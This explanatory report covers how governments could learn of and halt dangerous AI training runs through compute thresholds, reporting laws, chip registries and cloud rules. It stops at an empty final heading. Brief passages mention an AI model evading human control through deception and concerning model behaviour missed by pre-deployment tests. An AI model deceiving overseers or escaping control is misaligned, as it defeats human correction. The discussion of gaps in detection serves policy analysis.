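# How governments could learn of high-risk AI projects and stop those whose risks cannot be managed

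## What governments would need to know and to be able to stop

Oversight of high-risk AI projects is how a government can find out that someone is building a dangerous AI model, judge how dangerous it is, and stop the work if nobody can make it safe. Many countries have overseen nuclear reactors, medicines and aircraft in this way for decades, but oversight of AI is recent and incomplete. Some laws now impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, and in June 2026 a US government order took two commercial models from the AI company Anthropic offline. How much such measures can achieve depends heavily on when in a project they take effect.

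An AI model of the kind at issue consists mostly of numbers called weights. The developer starts with weights close to random, feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. This computation, called a training run, takes place on specialised chips, usually GPUs (graphics processing units), and often lasts weeks or months. Engineers measure its size in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. When the run ends, anyone with a copy of the weights can run or modify the model without repeating the training.

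Governments worry about severe harms from AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples a model that lets a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, a model capable of catastrophic cyberattacks, and a model that evades human control by deception. People disagree about how likely these are, most of all about loss of control. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it is likely enough to be a concern.

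### How much computing a training run takes

Four quantities determine the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. For language models it is between 20 and 60 per cent, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Chips run below their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier steps. The study gives the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100, a standard training chip of recent years, as close to 10^15 FLOP per second.

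Several laws and proposals use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for training runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s provide 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of that size would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 H100s, it would take about eight years. Erben and colleagues report that few people expect training runs ever to last longer than a year, so a developer with 1,000 H100s could not realistically complete such a run.

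Newer chips change the answer. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, the usual format in training, and at 17.5 × 10^15 with less precise 8-bit numbers, which some developers have begun to use. If utilisation stays at 40 per cent, which is an assumption, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

| Chips | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
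|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 days | under 2 days |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 10 weeks | 17 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2 years | 5.5 months |

The last figure in the table means that a hidden project could be hard to spot. A thousand Rubin chips fit in fourteen of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. At NVIDIA's ratio of 40,000 chips to a 100-megawatt site, they need about 2.5 megawatts, which is small for a data centre.

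However, the largest training runs now exceed 10^26 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Our thousand Rubin chips would need more than two years to match Grok 4's run, even with 8-bit numbers. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. That range is too wide for anyone to say with confidence how long a given number of chips will remain too few.

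A developer can also calculate the total from the design of the model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of data, so the total is roughly 6 × weights × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that this method and the hardware formula usually agree to within a factor of two. Developers closely guard the details of their models and data, but a cloud company or chip seller can give a government much of what the hardware formula needs.

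### What an outsider can see at each stage

A project leaves traces well before it produces a model. Erben and colleagues put infrastructure planning three to twelve months before training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) used statements about power supply, financial filings and studies of data centres to estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. It is much harder to tell what the chips are for. One million H100s could handle dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, and OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users. Watching only the best-known companies would also leave gaps, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together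 probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. At this stage a government can still block a chip sale or a cloud contract before any dangerous model exists, but even the developer has only a rough idea of what it will train.

In Erben and colleagues' timetable, the developer then settles the model's design one to three months before training, runs small trials two to six weeks before, and commits the chips days to two weeks before. By then it can forecast the size of the run with high confidence. Outsiders see almost none of this unless the developer tells them. A refusal at this point would waste the developer's preparations and cause some delay, but most of the computing budget would still be unspent.

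Training typically lasts two to six months. Developers have mostly used faster chips to train larger models rather than to shorten training. The data centre's operator, which may be the developer itself, can see when tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network work for weeks, and this is good evidence of a large training run. A government can still stop the run before the model is complete, but developers save copies of the weights throughout training, called checkpoints, and someone could later resume from the last one.

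Developers begin to learn what an AI system can do when they test it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often discover a system's capabilities only after training, or even after release, so governments use the amount of computation as a stand-in for danger. Anderljung and colleagues add that particular abilities can improve suddenly as models grow, and that nobody can test for everything a general model might do. Outsiders learn the results if the developer shares them or lets others run tests. At this stage a government can still prevent the model's use, but the weights already exist.

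Internal use often comes next. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may work with versions that comply with any request, and may let the model write to the company's code or launch further training runs, which no outside customer could do. Internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage and independent research that follow a public release, so regulators cannot reliably work out for themselves which systems exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual definition is too narrow, since a model on public sale may also be doing sensitive research inside the company. It would count any model that carries out such privileged tasks. This is a fair point for anyone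 drafting a disclosure rule, though models that no outsider has seen are harder to discover.

Stix and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies sometimes use models internally for a long time before release, and argued that they may have reason to keep their best future models internal permanently. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the forum discussion *From Claude Mythos' system card*, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April (*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*). Anthropic had set aside 24 hours for safety tests before it let staff use the model as an agent. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's published safety assessment, those tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which was found only during monitored internal use. A regulator that had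 every test result on 24 February would therefore still not have known about that behaviour.

People inside the companies have since begun to worry about the gap between private and public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's summary of that report, *'Stop training new models'*, describes the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones and links such models to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. While a model stays inside one company, a government that knows about it can at least direct an order at that company alone.

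Release makes the model visible to everybody. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can still switch the service off, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy. Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within about a week. Anderljung and colleagues note that weights can also be stolen before the public has heard of the model.

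### Why training is easier to stop than use

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. This is plausible because the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte and one Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four chips can hold the whole model. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, but someone who wants to misuse the model needs to run only one copy.

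Modifying a model can also take little compute. Erben and colleagues examined a common method of adjusting a finished model to people's preferences, as applied to a version of Llama 3.1. It used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The overall gain was marginal, but they warn that such techniques can considerably strengthen particular abilities, including ones that matter for safety.

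A government that tries to contain a dangerous model after training therefore has many more machines to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the main training phase tends to need the most computing and is the easiest to monitor, while a dangerous model that is already widely available may require monitoring of everyday use. Cloud companies could help with some of that monitoring, but *Beyond Training* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that people can run open models without going through large cloud providers.

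Deleting the model does not settle the matter either, because a company that erases every copy may be unable to prove it. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and checkpoints, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Barnett therefore concludes that a successful regime would most likely have to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models.

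That conclusion depends on a broad definition. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enormous harm itself, if it could substantially help to build one that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. A rule that blocked every such model might stop a great deal of useful work. Barnett also allows that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time on a great many chips, it may be feasible to run it that way only in the large data centres that a government would already be watching. The difference in hardware is well established, but how far it makes later control hopeless depends on how much computing the harm requires.

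The case for early knowledge rests on this difference. Before training, a government can stop a project most easily and with the best chance of success, but it has to judge a model that nobody has tested. Six months later it may have good evidence of danger, but it may also have several copies of the weights to account for. Barnett adds that there are no clear points of no return, since nobody knows beforehand exactly which abilities a model will have or how many untracked chips would be too many. He therefore thinks governments should act early. Someone who thinks the harms unlikely could accept all of this and still prefer to wait for test results, because early refusals will sometimes block harmless projects.

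### Four requirements

Whichever moment a government chooses, it has to meet four requirements.

To stop a high-risk AI project, a government must know that it exists. Barnett warns that if governments lack visibility into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials had heard of it. Legal powers do not solve this problem. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from September 2025, which would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but only from companies they already knew to investigate.

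A government must understand the risk well enough to tell a dangerous project from one that is merely large. The amount of computation a project uses helps the government decide where to look, but it cannot show whether a model would help someone make a weapon or whether the developer's precautions would work.

A government must have the legal power to act at the stage the project has reached. Under the same bill, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system to outsiders, so it would not cover a model used only internally, however dangerous it was.

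Someone must also be able to carry out the order. Stopping a training run means halting the chips and securing the checkpoints. Stopping internal use of a model means cutting off access for staff and for any software that runs the model automatically, then checking that nobody restores it. Once other people hold the weights, an order to the developer does not affect their copies, and the government has to find each holder separately.

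## Making developers declare their training runs

A government can learn of a training run most directly by requiring the developer to report it. Developers plan large runs in detail before starting them, so describing the project takes little extra work. The requirement also makes failing to report an offence. If officials later discover a large undeclared run, they can act on the missing report before they know anything about the model.

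A law that creates such a duty has to settle who must report, what triggers the report, when it is due, what it must contain and how the government will punish a developer that fails to report. Timing is important to a government that may want to stop the project. Notice before training lets officials ask questions before there is a model to contain, whereas by the time of release the developer's staff may have used the model for months.

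If the duty to report begins when a model passes the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the report may describe an almost finished model, because a run only slightly larger than the threshold passes it near the end of training. To get an earlier report, legislators have to attach the duty to the developer's plan or to the start of training. This is practical because developers can forecast the size of a run before it begins.

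### The US reporting order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The term meant broad and capable models that could threaten security or public safety. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, each company had to tell the government about its training and how it secured that training, about who held the model weights and how the company protected those weights, and about the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

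Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the order had a second trigger for data centres with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second. That is the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to collect information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so the prison term was the stronger deterrent. Commerce announced on social media that it had begun to require reports by 29 January 2024, but the Institute found no published details of the requirements.

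Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups doubted that the Act allowed any of this. Some argued that the Act deals with production, not restrictions, and others that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers both arguments legally dubious, but it finds the order unusual because the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. Nobody had sued over the order when the Institute wrote its analysis.

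In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to report any run above 10^26 FLOP that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Commerce had not finalized the rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump, on his first day in office, revoked the order it was meant to carry out. The reporting duty was also vulnerable because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew every few years. The 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

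### Two weeks' notice in the European Union

The EU put its reporting duty into legislation. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the US figure, counts as having "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this criterion or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include information showing that the criterion is met, and the developer may argue that the model is an exception. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself, and it can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

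The notice comes early because the duty to give it begins once the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. According to the Act's introductory recitals, developers can know this before training ends because training takes considerable planning. A company planning a model on the scale of Grok 4, which took about fifty times the EU threshold, would know when it drew up its budget. But developers have two weeks to give notice, and at the utilisation assumed earlier, 100,000 Rubin chips perform 10^25 FLOP in about 17 hours. A developer that planned a modest run at short notice could therefore lawfully report it after it had finished. Most large runs last at least two months, so the Commission should hear of them while they are still in progress.

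The duty applies only to companies that place a model on the EU market. The recitals exclude a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that trains a model for its own research and never sells it may therefore not have to notify the Commission.

### The FRONTIER Act

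The main proposal for a new US duty is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors: Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam.

The bill has moved slowly since. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Subramanyam wanted the committee to add provisions on keeping models contained and vote on the bill in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House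 vote in December.

Then the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill, which would keep stricter state laws that the July version would have overridden. The full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The changes include disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

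The July text sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each model by the time of release; reports of safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
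| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The printed bill gives the threshold as 10 × 26 operations, or 260 if read literally. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the intended figure, 10^26.

Under these definitions, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the run, but it does not have to tell anyone that it has started. Its first report on a model is due when it deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders for purposes other than development or testing. A company that keeps the model to itself never has to file that report. Large developers would also have to send the government summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. These summaries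 might reveal a secret model once staff were using it, but too late to prevent its training.

The registry would not fill this gap, because registration would not cover models, chips or training runs. A large developer would have to give its names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of those that had registered. A developer that had just become large would also have 90 days to register, and 10,000 Rubin chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less time than that, about ten weeks.

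Many newcomers would not have to register. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million, far less than the $1 billion in spending required for the large tier. Because that tier also requires $50 million in revenue, a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could spend several billion dollars and stay in the bottom tier. It would have to report safety incidents, but if it released nothing and had no incidents, the government might never hear from it.

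The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. A company that only just qualifies as large spends on average more than $300 million a year on AI, so the penalty would add about 1 per cent to that. Other breaches of the same section carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The attorney general can also ask a court to order compliance. The bill bars unregistered large developers from developing frontier models, so a court could presumably halt the work until the company registered.

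Suppose that a company starts a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP tomorrow. What the government hears depends on the law that applies:

| Rule | When the developer must report | Would officials learn of the run while it is under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Once it shows an intent to train the model | Yes, probably before it starts |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Usually, if the company plans to offer the model in the EU |
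| FRONTIER Act, registration | Within 90 days of becoming a large developer, once the rule is in force | No, they learn only who the company is |
| FRONTIER Act, model report | By the time of release | No |

Of these, only the EU's rule is in force. Congress could bring the FRONTIER Act closer to it with a fairly small change, by adding the size, location and start date of each planned run to the registration and extending registration to the bottom tier. Developers would have reason to object, since their training plans are valuable to competitors and thieves. But the bill already keeps contact details out of the public list, and Congress could do the same for training plans.

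### What happens to a threshold over time

All of these rules use a number of FLOP to decide who must report, and that number means less each year as training becomes more efficient. If a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the amount needed falls each year by a factor r, which is between 3 and 60 on the estimates that Barnett cites, then after t years it takes

10^26 / r^t FLOP.

After two years at the slow rate, matching today's 10^26 level would take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25. At the fast rate it would take 10^26 / 3,600, or about 2.8 × 10^22. A thousand Rubin chips, which would need two years for the original run, could finish in about 80 days in the slow case and under five hours in the fast case. These estimates assume that progress keeps a constant pace and that the computation needed for the abilities that worry governments falls as quickly as that needed for general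 performance. Either assumption could be wrong. But even at the slow rate, a developer could reach today's 10^26 level in two years' time with a ninth of the computation that the FRONTIER Act requires before any duty applies, and would only just pass the EU's threshold.

Meanwhile, if the largest runs continue to grow fivefold a year, the largest in two years will use more than 10^28 FLOP, over a hundred times the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A fixed threshold would then cover many models far behind the leaders, while missing small ones with abilities that only the leaders have today. People who want the law to cover only the most advanced developers will want the threshold to rise, while those who worry about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, will want it to fall, because the ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce.

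Changes in training methods also complicate the count. In the first and traditionally largest phase, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers increasingly follow this with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems many times and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. In January 2025, amid reports that larger pretraining runs had disappointed their developers, Caputo warned that thresholds designed around pretraining could miss models that gained their abilities through later methods. Total training computation has continued to grow, so thresholds still cover the biggest companies, but a model can now cross one well after pretraining ends. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning passes a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts both.

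The FRONTIER Act counts both. Caputo thought that doing so would stretch the wording of the EU's law, though its recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total. It is harder to decide which computation counts as part of reinforcement learning. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, while training takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts at a problem and trains on one, generation takes 20 operations per weight for every 6 used in training. A count that left out the attempts would miss more than three-quarters of the computation. The bill's wording seems broad enough to include them, but the Commerce Department would have to specify that they count.

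The bill is also unclear about models that change hands. It adds the compute used in the original training run to that of any later modification, so a small firm that downloads an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and adjusts it slightly might become a frontier developer. Another reading is that the firm has no obligations because it did not train the original model itself. The first reading would cover thousands of harmless projects, and the second would exempt a developer who made a dangerous change with little compute.

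Some of a model's ability comes from the computing it uses when answering, rather than from training. "Reasoning" models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when they run for longer. Two copies of the same model can therefore achieve different results depending on how much computing their users buy, but a training threshold treats them as identical. Caputo expects such methods to let more companies compete at the frontier. That would make the job harder for regulators who rely on knowing a handful of leading developers by name, which he suspects is how the EU's system works in practice.

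Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, so that the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities without repeating its training. Pretraining a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount that Caputo gives for leading models at the time, takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it further on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers adds only 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The total is below both the EU and the US thresholds, even though the stronger model may have been far above them. Counting the computation that produced the answers would hardly change the total, and counting the stronger model's entire training would make every small company that learns from a large model a frontier developer. However, distillation requires a stronger model, so a government that learned of that model in time would at least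 have warning that smaller models with some of its abilities might follow.

### Spending thresholds and lower limits

One response is to look at how much a company spends. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it, and adds up the spending of affiliated companies. This total includes spending on reinforcement learning, failed experiments and data. Better algorithms do not automatically reduce it, because leading companies tend to use the savings to train more capable models.

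But the bill uses spending only to rank developers that have already passed 10^26 FLOP. A company that spent $10 billion on AI and kept every model at 9 × 10^25 would have no duties under it. Congress could instead make spending a separate trigger, so that any company above $1 billion had to declare its training runs whatever their size. This would work well for rich companies with efficient methods, but it would do little about a small group that reproduces last year's abilities for a few million dollars, since a better algorithm reduces both the money and the computation the project needs. It is also hard for outsiders to check a privately owned company's spending. A sensible law would probably use both measures, with computation to catch individual large runs and spending to catch companies that are likely to find ways around the computation threshold.

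The other response is to let regulators lower the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as technology changes, and it can also classify a model as having systemic risk based on its abilities. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department replace the order's initial thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the official in charge must consider at least every two years whether to raise the thresholds, but may not lower them. The bill requires the official to take account of advances in algorithms and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, yet better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the thresholds.

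A regulator that could both raise and lower the threshold, and had to explain each change publicly, could respond much faster than Congress. The bill has spent more than four months in the House without a floor vote, and on Barnett's figures the computation needed for a given ability falls at least threefold in a year. Allowing the regulator only to raise the threshold would, however, assure companies that it would not gradually extend its authority to smaller and smaller firms, and Congress could still lower the threshold itself.

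Lowering the threshold brings in more developers, most of them harmless, and gives officials more reports to read. Barnett also points out that as dangerous models become cheaper, people will be able to train them on small clusters that nobody monitors. A government can require the owners of those clusters to report, but it will have few ways to notice if they do not.

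## Finding training runs through chips, data centres and cloud records

A developer that does not report a training run still has to buy or rent thousands of chips, house them and power them. Chip makers, cloud companies, utilities and banks keep records of these steps, and satellites can photograph the larger buildings. A government using these records and images could probably find most large data centres, but it could easily miss a site with a thousand chips. Even at a known site, it would struggle to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

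### Sales records and a chip registry

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each export-controlled good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chip sellers know their direct customers, so officials could use sales records to notice that a little-known company had bought enough chips for a large training run.

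Outside researchers have traced most frontier AI chips to their owners without such access. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and is ten times the number of H100s that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month.

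The ceiling is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power had a margin of error of more than a quarter in each direction. Errors for different companies partly cancel out in a world total, but even a 5 per cent error in that total would amount to another million chips.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, but it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Barnett says relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, so a government that could demand companies' records should be able to locate far more than 15 per cent.

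A registry would let governments track advanced chips systematically. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identifier, recording each change of owner, and sending auditors to check a random sample. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

The United States has only parts of a chip registry. Under an export rule of November 2026, American companies that receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil avoid a licence requirement only if the Commerce Department gets monthly reports. These reports include the buyer, its ultimate parent company, the destination, the product and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nothing similar covers sales inside the United States, where a permanent registry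 would probably need an act of Congress. The unfinished reporting rule of 2024 would have covered the largest American clusters. It would have applied to those that met the computing speed threshold in Executive Order 14110 and had a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024). About 25,000 Rubin chips now reach that computing speed in 16-bit calculation.

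A registry started today would work best for new chips. Barnett thinks tracking production is much easier than finding chips already sold. Some governments might also refuse to list the chips in their military data centres.

### Location checks on exported chips

A registry contains what owners report, and a location check can test whether the report is true. In one method, the chip answers a signal from a server whose position is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each signal has to go there and back, so a reply that takes t milliseconds means that

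distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Measurements from several servers can usually show which country a chip is in, but not which building.

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. It is now likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

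The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure there is a way to tell whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted to countries such as China. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as an alternative to signals from the chip, and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners who know when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The objection is sound, but the department could meet it by making the audits unannounced.

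Chip companies and lawmakers have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but on 30 November it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for US government audits. Nvidia is the largest seller of chips, so its decision to require this software weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible.

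These checks are meant to catch smuggling. They would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, so they would not help reveal an undeclared American project.

### What is known about smuggling

Public evidence on chip smuggling comes mostly from individual cases and gives no reliable total. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

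A single smuggling case could supply enough chips for a large training run. Assuming a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, a billion dollars buys 25,000 chips. If these were H100s and one buyer put them all in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Smugglers may well sell to many buyers instead, in which case no single buyer could do this.

Smuggling also weakens other methods of detection because, as Barnett notes, smuggled chips may be missing from both financial and supply-chain records. And governments can be slow to act on their suspicions. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and major Nvidia customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce did not add the company to its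 list of restricted buyers until 23 November 2026.

### Records of cloud customers

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud company, which then knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Know-your-customer rules make cloud companies check and record who their customers are, and can require them to report certain uses.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders it was based on.

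Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but apparently they could rent them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Under the rule of November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

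The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000 units, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

Measured at the same 16-bit precision, fewer than 200 Rubin chips would exceed the limit. The limit is very low, since 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so officials don't have to treat each building separately.

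Suppliers must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that operators may also need to find out about their customers' customers. But most of this information stays with the companies unless someone applies for a licence or the Commerce Department investigates.

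The rule may also face a legal challenge. Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers have also agreed to put in the defence bill, would separately limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

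None of these measures would reveal an undeclared project by an American or European company. To find such projects, Congress could require every large cloud provider to report any customer, domestic or foreign, that used more than a certain number of chips for several weeks. Customers would object that this exposes their business plans. Belfield suggests a milder version in which auditors receive detailed but anonymous reports of how the largest data centres are used. Neither version would help much when a developer owns its data centre, because the developer would be reporting on itself.

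### Satellite images and electricity

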